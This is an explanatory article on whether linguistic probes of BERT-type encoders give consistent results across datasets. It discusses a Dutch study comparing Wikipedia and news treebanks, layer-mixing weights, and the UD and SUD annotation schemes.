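# Do linguistic probes give the same results on different datasets, and what does agreement show?

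## What a probe measures and where the dataset comes in

A linguistic probe is a small classifier trained to predict a grammatical property of a word, such as whether it is a noun or a verb, from the vectors (lists of numbers) that a language model, called the encoder, computes for that word. If the probe predicts the property well in sentences it was not trained on, researchers usually conclude that the encoder's vectors carry information about the property. The method spread after Google released BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words, in 2018, and much of the accepted view of grammar inside such models is based on it. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models of BERT's general type. Of the 147 probing studies whose outcomes they checked, 85% reported recovering syntactic information.

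A probe needs labelled examples from a particular corpus, such as newspaper articles that linguists have annotated word by word. Its score therefore depends on the corpus as well as the encoder, and an apparent finding about the model may instead reflect newspaper prose or one team's annotation habits. One obvious check is to repeat the experiment on another corpus. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) did this for Dutch and found mostly the same results on two corpora of different genres. The value of such agreement depends on what contributes to a probe's score.

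### Tags, heads and relations

A treebank is a corpus whose sentences carry annotations of their grammatical structure. Many of the treebanks in probing work follow Universal Dependencies (UD), a shared annotation scheme that an open community of contributors maintains for many languages. As Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Dependencies v2*, describe it, the scheme divides a text into words, gives each word a part-of-speech tag and some morphological information, and then records the syntactic relations between words. Here is a short sentence in that form, cut down from an example clause in de Marneffe et al. (2021), in *Universal Dependencies*:

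| Word | Part-of-speech tag | Head | Relation to the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | DET (determiner) | army | det |
| army | NOUN | destroyed | nsubj (subject) |
| completely | ADV (adverb) | destroyed | advmod (adverbial modifier) |
| destroyed | VERB | none | root |
| the | DET (determiner) | city | det |
| city | NOUN | destroyed | obj (object) |

The tag belongs to a single word. A word's head is the word it depends on. For example, "city" depends on "destroyed" because it is the verb's object. An arc links a word to its head, and the relation label gives the type of the arc. Every word has exactly one head except the root, which has none, so the arcs of a sentence form a tree. Universal Dependencies defines 37 universal relations, and individual languages may add subtypes.

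The Universal Dependencies collection grew from 157 treebanks in 90 languages in version 2.5, which the Dutch study used, to 339 treebanks in 186 languages in version 2.17, released in November 2025 (Universal Dependencies, *Download UD treebanks*). Zeman et al. (2026) report in *Universal Dependencies 2.18* that the May 2026 release has about 2.3 million sentences. Anyone who wants a second corpus can therefore often find one in the same language and annotation scheme.

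Treebanks that share the Universal Dependencies (UD) scheme can still contain different kinds of text. The Chinese treebanks include one of patent claims, one of essays by learners of Mandarin, and one that combines film subtitles with the proceedings of Hong Kong's legislature. The labels may also be produced in different ways. The Basque treebank is an automatic conversion of an older one with its own annotation, while annotators labelled the Buryat treebank by hand, directly in UD.

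### From vectors to a score

An encoder of BERT's type processes a sentence in layers. Layer 0 is close to a dictionary look-up, where a word gets the same starting vector whatever its neighbours are. Each later layer recomputes every vector and mixes in information from the other words in the sentence, so the vectors for "book" in "book a room" and "read a book" grow less alike from layer to layer. BERT-base, the smaller of the standard BERT models, has twelve layers above layer 0. Each word therefore has thirteen vectors, one per layer, and a researcher can train a separate probe on each layer's vectors.

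To probe for part-of-speech tags, a researcher runs the treebank's training sentences through the encoder and stores each word's vector $h$ at the chosen layer. The simplest probe is linear. It computes $Wh + b$, which gives one number for each possible tag, and predicts the tag with the highest number. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to match the predictions to the annotated tags as closely as possible, and the score is the share of words tagged correctly in held-out test sentences. BERT-base's vectors have 768 entries and UD has 17 tags, so this probe has only about 13,000 adjustable weights.

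The encoder's weights stay frozen throughout. If they could change, the encoder would learn grammar from the treebank during the experiment, and the score would no longer show what the vectors held beforehand. Some work described as probing does not follow this rule. In the *Proceedings of the Ninth Workshop on Universal Dependencies (UDW 2026)*, Matsuda and Asahara track the growth of syntactic ability across 24 stages of a language model's pretraining with "LoRA probing", which fine-tunes the model through a small set of added weights. Their method measures how readily the model learns to parse at each stage, rather than what a probe can extract from fixed vectors.

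In probing work, "dependency parsing" covers two tasks, both of which involve pairs of words. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) define them in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*. In arc prediction, the probe receives the vectors of two words and predicts whether one is the head of the other. The correct answer is yes for "destroyed" and "city" and no for "completely" and "city". In arc labelling, which they call arc classification, the probe receives the vectors of two words connected by an arc and predicts their relation, such as obj for "destroyed" and "city". In both tasks, the input consists of the two vectors and their elementwise product, written $[w_1, w_2, w_1 \odot w_2]$.

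Scores on the two tasks aren't comparable. For arc prediction, Liu and colleagues paired every true arc with a false one, made by replacing the head with another random word from the sentence, so guessing scores 50%. Finding a word's head in an actual parse is harder, because it means choosing among all the other words in the sentence. Arc labelling has dozens of possible answers, but the probe is given the correct head. On the same newswire treebank, probes on BERT-base reached 88.8% for arc prediction and 95.9% for arc labelling at their best layers, but this doesn't show that BERT represents relation types better than it represents heads.

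*Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* (Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer, 2018) used an earlier version of arc prediction, in which the probe predicted only whether two words stand in a parent-child relation in the dependency tree. So when two papers report "dependency" results on different corpora, the first thing to check is whether their probes were trained on the same task.

### What the score depends on

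Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, writes the score as a function of four things:

$$PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder and $D_O$ is the data it was trained on. The probe $g$ maps the encoder's vectors at layer $l$, $f_l(x)$, to a predicted property. $D_P$ is the probing dataset, the annotated corpus on which the researcher trains and tests the probe. $PERF$ is the performance measure the researcher reports, most often accuracy.

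Each of the four can change a probe's results, and the experiments of Liu and colleagues vary all of them. Changing $g$ alone, from a linear probe to one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units, raised accuracy at predicting the label of a word's great-grandparent in the phrase-structure tree from 67.5% to 78.8%. They varied $D_O$ by training ELMo, a recurrent network, as a language model on different corpora. Its first layer averaged 65.9 over their target tasks when the network was trained on the text of a single treebank, and 79.1 when it was trained on a corpus of 800 million words. For $f$, two encoders with different architectures, both trained on that larger corpus, scored 95.6% and 95.1% at part-of-speech tagging on the same web treebank. With only $D_P$ changed, a probe on BERT-base tagged newswire with 97.0% accuracy and web text with 95.2%.

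Like that last pair, a comparison across corpora is meant to change only the treebank while keeping the type of probe, the encoder and its pretraining fixed. But a new treebank changes several parts of $D_P$ at once. It brings new sentences, often from another genre, and nearly always a different number of training examples. It may also use different labels or apply the same labels differently. Any of these could cause a difference in scores.

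Under the heading "Datasets vs. tasks", Belinkov discusses a more general point that he credits to a paper he wrote with Ravichander and Hovy. Researchers want to make claims about tasks, but datasets are imperfect proxies for tasks. Part-of-speech tagging, as a task, means assigning the right tag to any word in any sentence of the language, but a probe is trained and tested on a finite set of sentences that people chose and annotated. "BERT encodes parts of speech" is therefore a claim about the task based on evidence from a dataset. The pretraining data raise the same problem. Encoders usually differ in $D_O$ as well as in architecture, so comparing two encoders often means comparing two training corpora as well.

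Belinkov wrote in 2021 that the effect of the probing dataset, "its size, composition, etc.", was not well studied. Some papers had reported results on several datasets for the same property, but he thought more careful work was necessary. The 2026 review by Graichen and colleagues gives little reason to think this has changed. They found very large differences in accuracy between languages, suspect that the particular test data are a main cause, and call for more standardised materials. The evidence they reviewed is also narrow, since 69% of the articles deal only with English, and BERT and its variants account for 58% of all results.

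### Repeating a probe and moving a probe

A researcher can use a second corpus in two ways, which address different questions. In replication across corpora, the researcher trains a separate probe on each corpus, tests each on held-out sentences from its own corpus, and compares the results. In transfer across corpora, the researcher trains one probe on one corpus and tests it on the other. The notation has a single place for the probing data, so it needs a small extension to show the difference. Here $g_A$ is a probe trained on corpus $A$, $g_B$ is one trained on $B$, and the last argument is now the test data only. Replication compares $PERF(g_A, f, D_O, A)$ with $PERF(g_B, f, D_O, B)$, while transfer measures $PERF(g_A, f, D_O, B)$.

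Probes trained separately on two datasets can both do well even if neither works on the other's dataset. Suppose an encoder gives each word a vector of two numbers, and a probe has to tell nouns from verbs, in equal shares, in a treebank of news and a treebank of chat messages. In the news sentences, the first number is high for nouns and low for verbs, and the second is noise. In the chat messages, the second number separates nouns from verbs, and the first is noise. A probe trained on news will rely on the first number and a probe trained on chat will rely on the second, so each will do well on the kind of text it was trained on. But the news probe will be right only about half the time on chat messages.

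In another case, the first number separates nouns from verbs in both kinds of text, but the chat treebank has only thirty training sentences. The probe trained on news works as well on chat messages as on news. The probe trained on chat does worse, even on chat, because it had too little training data.

| Invented accuracy | Trained on news, tested on news | Trained on chat, tested on chat | Trained on news, tested on chat |
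|---|---|---|---|
| Different numbers carry the distinction | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Same number carries it, small chat treebank | 95% | 80% | 95% |

In the top row, the results replicate but the probe doesn't transfer. The encoder doesn't have a single way of marking nouns, though the two matching scores of 95% could suggest that it does. In the bottom row, the probe transfers but the results don't replicate, for a reason unrelated to the encoder. The Dutch result is a case of replication, as are most reports that probing results are "consistent across datasets".

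### Which result is supposed to be stable

"The same results" can also mean the same absolute score, the same layer curve (the score plotted over the encoder's layers), the same best layer (where that curve peaks) or, if the study covers several encoders, the same ranking of them. Much of the interest in probing lies in the curves. The best-known claim about them comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which found that the regions of BERT responsible for tagging, parsing and then the more semantic tasks come in the same order in which older language-processing software ran those tasks. That claim depends on the order of the peaks, so it could still hold if a change of corpus moved every score by five points, but not if the change reversed that order.

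In practice, two datasets can agree on one of these results and differ on another. Liu and colleagues ran their part-of-speech probes on two English treebanks, the Penn Treebank (newswire) and the English Web Treebank. For BERT-base, the curves have much the same shape, rising steeply from layer 0 to the middle layers and then falling by less than one and a half points by layer 12. The absolute scores differ at every layer, by more than three points at layer 0 and by less than two in the middle. The best layer is 6 on newswire and 8 on web text, but this is weak evidence of a real shift, since the gap between those two layers is 0.15 points on one treebank and 0.06 on the other. Comparing only the best layers would therefore suggest a disagreement that is hardly visible in the full curves.

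The ranking of encoders changed more. BERT-large came fifth of six encoders at tagging newswire and first at tagging web text. The top three on newswire were all versions of ELMo, which was trained on newswire, so a match between $D_O$ and $D_P$ may have helped them. However, the experiment wasn't designed to test this, and the top five scores were within 0.6 points of each other. In arc prediction, with the same encoders and corpora, BERT-large came first on both treebanks.

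## The Dutch study of news and encyclopedia text

De Vries and colleagues also compared curves over layers, and found that they agreed between two Dutch corpora. These curves show each layer's weight in a probe that uses all the layers together, rather than the probe's accuracy at each layer. How much the agreement shows depends on how the probe's weights are set and how much the two corpora differ.

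### Encoders, treebanks and probes

The comparison of corpora was a by-product. De Vries and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the layer-by-layer picture of English BERT holds for models of other languages, and they studied two encoders. The first, BERTje, is a model for Dutch alone. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2019), in *BERTje*, describe how they built it to the design of BERT-base. The second, multilingual BERT or mBERT, also has twelve layers, and its training text was Wikipedia in 104 languages, including Dutch. The 2020 study probed both encoders on four tasks with six datasets. Entity recognition and coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing) had one dataset each. Only tagging and dependency relations had two, both from version 2.5 of Universal Dependencies:

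| | UD-LassySmall | UD-Alpino |
|---|---|---|
| Text, as the study describes it | Wikipedia | news |
| Training sentences | 5,787 | 12,264 |
| Training words | 75,165 | 185,999 |
| Training arcs | 69,293 | 173,619 |
| Test words | 11,581 | 11,053 |
| Part-of-speech tags | 16 | 16 |
| Relation labels | 34 | 34 |

The study calls its second task dependency parsing, but its probes only label arcs and never have to find a head. Its consistent result for "parsing" therefore doesn't cover attachment, the part of parsing where long or unusual sentences cause the most trouble. The probes also differ from those of Liu and colleagues in that they receive the dependent's whole phrase. For the arc from "destroyed" to "city", the probe would receive "destroyed" and "the city". The extra words can reveal the label. For example, a Dutch phrase that begins with *door* ("by") and depends on a passive verb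 is usually the agent, and the probe receives the vector for *door* along with the noun.

The probe is much bigger than a linear one. BERT-type encoders split rarer words into pieces, and a phrase has several words, so the probe has to combine a sequence of vectors into one. De Vries and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM, a small recurrent network that processes the sequence in both directions, with two layers and a hidden size of 256. This gives the probe roughly a million or more adjustable weights, compared with about 13,000 for a linear tagger. It receives only the vectors inside the word or phrase, so any information about the rest of the sentence has to come from the encoder. But a probe this large can learn a good deal from the labels themselves, and the study included no control task (a task with arbitrary labels) to measure how much.

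For every encoder, dataset and layer, de Vries and colleagues trained two probes, one on that layer's vectors alone and one on a weighted mix of that layer and all the layers below it. The mixing probe for layer 12 therefore received all thirteen layers, and the study compares the curves of that probe's learned weights.

### How a probe weighs the layers

The method comes from Tenney and colleagues, who borrowed the mixing step from ELMo. Let $h_i^{(\ell)}$ be the vector of word piece $i$ at layer $\ell$, and let $L$ be the top layer. The probe's input for that piece is

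$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s^{(\ell)} = \frac{e^{a^{(\ell)}}}{\sum_{k=0}^{L} e^{a^{(k)}}}$$

The numbers $a^{(0)}, \dots, a^{(L)}$ can take any value. The second formula, called a softmax, turns them into mixing weights $s^{(\ell)}$ that are positive and sum to one. The factor $\gamma$ scales the whole mix. Training adjusts $\gamma$ and the $a^{(\ell)}$ together with the rest of the probe. For a twelve-layer encoder, the mixing adds only fourteen parameters. The same weights apply to every word in the corpus.

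Take an encoder with just three layers, numbered 0 to 2, and suppose training ends with $a = (0, 1.61, 1.39)$. The exponentials are about 1, 5 and 4, so the mixing weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. If some word has the vectors $(1, 0)$, $(2, 4)$ and $(0, 5)$ at the three layers, and $\gamma$ is 1, the probe receives

$$0.1\,(1, 0) + 0.5\,(2, 4) + 0.4\,(0, 5) = (1.1,\ 4.0)$$

Tenney and colleagues interpret a higher weight as evidence that the layer holds more information for the task. To sum up a whole curve in one number, they use its centre of gravity, the average layer number under the weights:

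$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s^{(\ell)}$$

In the example this is $0 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1.3$. The number is handy for ranking tasks, but it hides the shape of the curve. Suppose that a probe trained on a second corpus learns the weights 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6:

| Invented weights | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First corpus | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
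| Second corpus | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The two centres match exactly, although the peak is at layer 1 on the first corpus and at layer 2 on the second, where layer 1 matters least. De Vries and colleagues note, when comparing their peaks with the English results, that a centre of gravity coincides with the peak only if the weights are roughly normally distributed. They compared whole curves instead, which is also the better way to compare corpora.

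### The finding and the inference

In both encoders, the weights rose to a peak between layers 5 and 9 and then fell. On every dataset, mBERT's weights peaked at an earlier layer than BERTje's. BERTje's probes put more weight on layer 0 than mBERT's, except in coreference, where the two encoders differed little. For both tagging and relations, de Vries and colleagues describe the Wikipedia and news curves as "mostly the same". They conclude that the probes are sensitive to the task and to the encoder's vectors, but "not overly sensitive to the specific data" used to train them.

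This conclusion compares two differences. It requires the curves for one task on two corpora to lie closer together than the curves for two tasks on one corpus. The study contains all the curves needed to check this, but the authors compared them by eye and give no number for how close they are. A simple candidate is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of weights:

$$D(A, B) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \left| s_A^{(\ell)} - s_B^{(\ell)} \right|$$

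This distance is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that put their weight on entirely different layers. In the invented example above, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.4$. A distance of 0.05 between tagging on Wikipedia and tagging on news would support the paper's conclusion if tagging and relation labelling on Wikipedia differed by 0.3, but not if they also differed by 0.05.

That number would be useful because the peaks all fell between layers 5 and 9, whatever the task and encoder, which left little room for a change of corpus to show. The curves are also smooth. De Vries and colleagues point out that neighbouring layers mostly ended up with similar weights, although the probe is given no information about the order of the layers. They take this as a sign that the encoder adds and removes useful information gradually, which is plausible. But two smooth curves with a single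 hump near the middle will look alike on a plot even if the difference between them is larger than the difference between two runs of the same probe.

Agreement between corpora shows even less when the curves are flat, because any two corpora would then appear to agree. Tenney and colleagues report how far the weights for each task depart from being equal, and on BERT-large the weights for two semantic tasks were close to uniform. The weights for syntactic tasks were more concentrated, so this is less of a worry for tagging and relations, but the Dutch study doesn't report how far its own weights depart from being equal.

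De Vries and colleagues never trained a probe on one treebank and tested it on the other, so even a close match between the curves wouldn't show whether the two probes use the same directions in the encoder's vectors.

### Weights and held-out accuracy

The mixing weights come from the training sentences alone, so De Vries and colleagues warn that they may not reflect how much each layer matters on unseen text. The warning is important because the layers with the largest weights can differ from those with the highest held-out accuracy.

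Tenney and colleagues measured both. For the second measure, which they call cumulative scoring, they trained a series of mixing probes, the first with access to layer 0 only, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on up. The gain from adding layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

where $P^{(\ell)}$ is the probe with access to layers 0 to $\ell$ and the score comes from held-out data. On the 24 layers of BERT-large, the gains for many tasks were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain this by shortcuts. Shallow statistics suffice for most examples, so accuracy jumps early, and the hard examples need the later layers. In part-of-speech tagging, 89% of the tags in one of their English datasets were already correct at layer 0. The two measures still put the tasks in much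 the same order, but anyone who asked "which layers do the work?" would get two answers.

De Vries and colleagues also computed these gains. The gains of the mixing probes and the changes between single-layer probes seemed to diverge more on the Wikipedia treebank than on the news treebank, so they chose the Wikipedia treebank for a closer study of tagging errors. They took this as a hint that the probes' mistakes shift more from layer to layer on Wikipedia text, but they didn't follow it up. The divergence doesn't contradict the claim about weights, but it is a difference between corpora in a paper that reports consistency.

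The closer study covers only 1,720 of the Wikipedia test words, because all 26 single-layer probes (thirteen for each encoder) tagged the other 85% correctly. On those 1,720 words, scores for closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, rose for about six layers and then stayed level. Scores for adjectives and adverbs fell again in the later layers, and verbs went on improving for longer than nouns. If different tags peak at different layers, the overall curve must depend on the mixture of tags, which varies with the corpus. The mixture does differ between the present releases of the two treebanks. Of the nouns and pronouns that are subjects of finite verbs, about 57% are nouns in the Wikipedia treebank, against 46% in the news one. Because the texts differ, the similarity of the overall curves is informative. But the tag-by-tag results come from Wikipedia alone, so this study can't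 show whether scores for adjectives and adverbs also fall in the later layers on news.

Scores can also differ between datasets even when the curves match. Before the probing study, de Vries and colleagues fine-tuned both encoders as taggers, allowing the encoders' weights to change. BERTje beat mBERT by 3.8 points on UD-LassySmall (96.3% against 92.5%), but by only 0.2 points on SoNaR-1, another Dutch corpus, with twelve coarse tags (98.5% against 98.3%). A researcher who used only SoNaR-1 would have thought the two encoders about equally good at tagging Dutch.

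### When weights reflect the length of the vectors

A mixing weight multiplies a vector, so a layer's weight depends on the length of its vectors as well as their usefulness. In the three-layer example, suppose that the encoder's layer 0 produced vectors a tenth as long but carrying the same information, so that the word above had $(0.1, 0)$ there instead of $(1, 0)$. The probe could still obtain the same mix, $(1.1, 4.0)$, with weights of about 0.53, 0.26 and 0.21 and a $\gamma$ of 1.9. The largest weight would move from layer 1 to layer 0, and the centre of gravity would drop from 1.3 to 0.68. Anyone who read the weights as a measure of usefulness would then conclude that the task depends mostly on the dictionary look-up.

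Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, argue that this has happened in practice. They measured the lengths (norms) of the vectors at each layer for samples of 500 word pieces. In XLNet, which has a different training objective from BERT's, the vectors at layer 0 were far shorter than those at any other layer. Earlier researchers had found a large mixing weight on XLNet's layer 0 in a coreference task and concluded that the model relies heavily on that layer. Fayyaz and colleagues think the large weight only compensated for the short vectors. They list the Dutch study among those that used mixing weights.

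In a comparison across corpora, this error would look like agreement. The lengths of the vectors depend largely on the encoder, so they would push the weights in the same direction on every corpus. Probes on XLNet could give layer 0 a high weight on news, Wikipedia and any other text. The curves would then be consistent across datasets, but it would be misleading to treat that consistency as a finding about grammar.

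The objection has less force against the Dutch results, because Fayyaz and colleagues found that BERT's vectors keep about the same length from layer to layer. They add that even minor differences might affect the weights, and they measured English BERT rather than BERTje or mBERT. Both share BERT's architecture, so large differences would be surprising, but BERTje's makers changed part of the training objective. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest an easy remedy, which is to normalise the vectors at every layer just before mixing them and then train the probe again. This is a sensible default for any new study that compares weights.

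They also avoided the weights by probing each layer separately and measuring codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the vectors. Relation labelling on English BERT-base was easiest by this measure at layer 8, which is within the range where the Dutch weights peak. So the peak in the middle layers of BERT-type encoders is probably not an artefact of vector length.

Vector length could cause an encoder to produce the same curve on any corpus, and there may be other causes unrelated to learned grammar. An untrained encoder with the same architecture but random weights would provide a more general check, but De Vries and colleagues did not include one. If its curves for Wikipedia and news also matched each other, matching curves alone would not be evidence of what BERTje learned in pretraining.

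### Where the two treebanks come from

De Vries and colleagues write that both treebanks consist of documents from Lassy Small, a hand-corrected corpus of about a million words of written Dutch. That is right for UD-LassySmall, which contains sentences from the Wikipedia section of that corpus, according to Universal Dependencies' *UD Dutch LassySmall*. The news treebank has a more mixed origin. In Universal Dependencies' *UD Dutch Alpino*, the training part consists of:

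- more than 7,000 sentences from the Eindhoven corpus;
- questions from a question-answering project;
- sentences from test suites that developers use to maintain a grammar;
- example sentences from the standard reference grammar of Dutch;
- one section of Lassy Small.

The Eindhoven sentences make up more than half of the 12,264 training sentences. They come from the original Alpino treebank, which the University of Groningen describes as including the newspaper part of the Eindhoven corpus. Instituut voor de Nederlandse Taal's *Manually annotated corpora* dates the Eindhoven texts to between 1960 and 1976. The validation and test sentences come entirely from Lassy Small. This difference shows in the study's sentence lengths. Sentences in the news treebank average about 15 words in the training part and 18.5 in the test part, while those in the Wikipedia treebank average 13 in both.

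The mixing weights depend on the training part, so the "news" curve reflects old newspaper text together with questions and grammarians' examples. The agreement therefore covers a wider range of sentences than the label suggests. But this isn't a clean comparison of two genres, and if the curves had differed, it would have been hard to attribute the difference to news.

The two treebanks differ much less in annotation than in text. Annotators at Groningen used the same tools and guidelines on the source material for both, and a script then converted their work to Universal Dependencies. Bouma lists both treebanks as the script's output in its repository, *lassy2ud*. The news treebank has been converted with this script only since version 2.1. For the first releases, its annotation passed through two other formats, with an occasional loss of information, according to Universal Dependencies.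 The Dutch study used version 2.5, so both of its treebanks had been converted with the same script.

The conversion's rule for auxiliaries shows why this matters. The original Dutch annotation doesn't separate auxiliaries from main verbs, but Universal Dependencies has a tag for each, so the converters drew up a list of auxiliaries. Universal Dependencies' *UD for Dutch* calls the choice of modals conservative. The only modals on the list are *kunnen*, *zullen*, *moeten* and *mogen*, while *willen* ("to want") stays a main verb. Both treebanks use the same eight auxiliaries, though an independent team of annotators might have chosen differently. A probe trained on either treebank has to reproduce this list, which partly means recognizing individual words. This gives the two curves a reason to match that has more to do with the converters' choices than with Dutch grammar.

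A researcher repeating the comparison should also note the release number, because UD-LassySmall has since grown to 17,120 sentences, more than twice the number in version 2.5. Universal Dependencies still describes a random shuffle of the sentences into training, validation and test parts, with sizes that match neither the study nor the current release. A researcher can find out only from the files whether the shuffle put sentences from the same article into different parts. If it did, the training and test text would be more similar than they appear, and test scores would be too high.

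### What text the encoders already knew

Agreement between two corpora is also easier to get if the encoder was pretrained on plenty of both kinds of text, as BERTje was. Its 12 gigabytes of training text include about 4 gigabytes of news and 1.5 gigabytes of Wikipedia, and most of the rest is novels. To keep test material out of SoNaR-500, one of their five sources, De Vries and colleagues removed every document that also appears in Lassy Small. But they report no such step for the Wikipedia dump of October 2019, which probably contains later versions of many of the articles in UD-LassySmall. If so, BERTje was trained on sentences later used to test the probes, though not on their grammatical labels. It is unclear how much that helps a probe. The effect may differ between the two treebanks, because they removed the Lassy Small documents that supply the news test sentences, at least from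 SoNaR-500.

Unlike BERTje, mBERT was trained only on Wikipedia, so its training included text like the Wikipedia treebank but not like the newspaper prose from the 1960s and 1970s. Yet the paper describes the curves for the two corpora as mostly the same for both models. The mBERT result is better evidence for the paper's conclusion than the BERTje result, because mBERT's training can't have prepared it equally for both corpora.

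Still, the encyclopedia and newspaper texts are both edited standard Dutch, written for the public. Neither treebank contains much of the spelling, slang or broken syntax of informal writing, and BERTje's developers had removed chats and tweets from SoNaR-500 because of their quality. A treebank of Dutch tweets would have differed more from both encoders' training data, making it a much harder test of whether the curves depend on the dataset.

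## Choosing the corpora: text, annotation scheme and label set

The two Dutch treebanks contain different texts, but the same script annotated both. Other comparisons use identical sentences and change only the annotation, and many published ones change everything at once. The choice of corpora therefore determines whether a comparison can separate the effect of the text from that of the annotation.

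### What can differ

Two corpora for "the same task" can differ in at least seven ways. The table gives the most natural interpretation of a result when the corpora differ in only one of these ways.

| What differs | If the results agree | If the results differ |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | The finding holds for more than one kind of text | The encoder represents the property less clearly in one genre, or that genre has more hard examples |
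| Annotation guidelines | The finding doesn't depend on the analysis of disputed constructions, or these are rare | The finding is partly about the analysis |
| Label inventory | Fine distinctions are about as easy to predict as coarse ones | One task is harder, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the encoder |
| Conversion procedure | The converters' rules don't drive the finding | One probe may have learned a converter's rule |
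| Annotation errors | The errors are too few to matter | The noisier corpus may put a lower ceiling on the score |
| Sentence length | The finding extends to longer sentences | Longer sentences have more distant heads and more candidates for each head |
| Overlap with pretraining text | Familiar sentences don't explain the score | Part of the score may come from familiarity |

Raw accuracy is a poor way to compare probes when their label sets differ, because choosing among 5 labels is usually easier than choosing among 200. If one set is a finer version of the other, the researcher can convert the fine-label predictions to coarse labels and score both probes on the coarse set.

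Annotation errors can raise or lower a probe's score. If 3% of the tags in a test set are wrong at random, a probe that tags every word correctly scores only 97%. But if annotators make the same mistake consistently, a probe can learn it from the training sentences, repeat it on the test sentences, and be marked correct.

Since these differences usually come in bundles, there are three basic designs:

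| Design | Example | Possible causes of a difference | What agreement supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scheme, new text | Spoken and written parts of one treebank | Genre, sentence length, familiarity to the encoder | The finding holds across kinds of text, under one analysis |
| Same text, new scheme | One treebank in UD and in another scheme | Guidelines, labels, conversion | The finding holds across analyses, for one kind of text |
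| New text and new scheme | Web text in UD, newswire in phrase-structure trees | Any of the seven | The finding is broad, unless two effects cancelled out |

The effects of two differences between corpora can cancel out, so that a probe's scores match even though both differences affected them. For example, moving from news to web text might lower the score by two points, while the web treebank's smaller label set raises it by two.

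Dividing a single treebank seems the cleanest way to change only the text, although the annotation can still differ between the parts. The Georgetown University Multilayer corpus (GUM) is an English treebank in UD that covers many genres. *Counting trees* (2025) divides it into a spoken part (interviews, vlogs, speeches, conversations, courtroom transcripts and podcasts) and a written part (biographies, fiction, academic writing, news and five other genres). GUM's annotators used an older scheme until 2018, when its developers converted the existing annotations to UD, and they have annotated later material directly in UD. *All Roads Lead to UD* (2019) lists interviews as the corpus's only spoken genre, so most of the spoken part must have been added later. A difference between a probe's scores on speech and writing could therefore come from the conversion. Comparing only documents added after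 the switch would remove that problem but leave a smaller corpus.

Researchers can also change the words in a corpus and keep the trees. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) does this for UD treebanks, producing sentences that keep their original structure but make little sense. A probe that relied on which words typically go together should do worse on them. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) also uses altered sentences to separate syntax from meaning, and reports that different sets of neurons capture each.

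### One phrase in two schemes

The easiest way to change the annotation scheme but keep the text is to convert a UD treebank into Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD). *SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies* (Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues, 2018) presents a scheme designed so that a program can translate between it and UD with almost no loss. The two schemes differ mainly in which words they treat as heads. In UD, content words such as nouns and verbs are heads, and function words depend on them. In SUD, the head of a phrase is the word that determines where the phrase can occur. "Mary" can be the subject of "slept" but "to Mary" can't, so "to" is the head of "to Mary".

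The phrase below comes from an example sentence in a comparison of the two schemes by Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*

| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| has | **chased** | **none (top of the phrase)** |
| chased | **none (top of the phrase)** | **has** |
| the | cat | cat |
| cat | chased | chased |
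| from | **room** | **chased** |
| the | room | room |
| room | **chased** | **from** |

Four of the seven words change heads, although nobody disputes what the phrase means. The tree also gets taller. The longest path down from the root has two arcs in UD (from "chased" to "room" to "from") and four in SUD (from "has" to "chased" to "from" to "room" to "the").

The SUD project also changes the labels, replacing 17 UD relations almost entirely with three main ones, for subjects, complements and modifiers. An arc-labelling probe therefore has fewer categories to tell apart in SUD unless the researcher keeps the optional subtypes. Part-of-speech tags stay the same, so researchers can't use this conversion to test a tagging result.

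### Results on UD and SUD trees

Kulmizev and colleagues probed mBERT and a set of monolingual ELMo models in 13 languages, using UD treebanks and their SUD conversions. Their probes had to find heads, unlike the Dutch study's, which labelled arcs. They used the structural probe, which learns a matrix $B$ such that $\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$ approximates the number of arcs between words $i$ and $j$ in the annotated tree. A second matrix does the same for each word's depth, the number of arcs between it and the root. An algorithm then builds a tree that links words with small predicted distances and gives every head a smaller predicted depth than its dependents. The score is the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words with the correct head.

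On average, UD trees scored higher than SUD trees. For mBERT the gap appeared at layer 3, reached 3 points at layer 7, and was 4 points when the probe used a learned mix of all the layers. The gap varied widely between languages. It exceeded 10 points at the best layers in Italian and Japanese, while SUD tended to score higher in Basque, and neither scheme was clearly ahead in Finnish, Korean and Turkish. Cutting every treebank to the size of the smallest left the gap almost unchanged.

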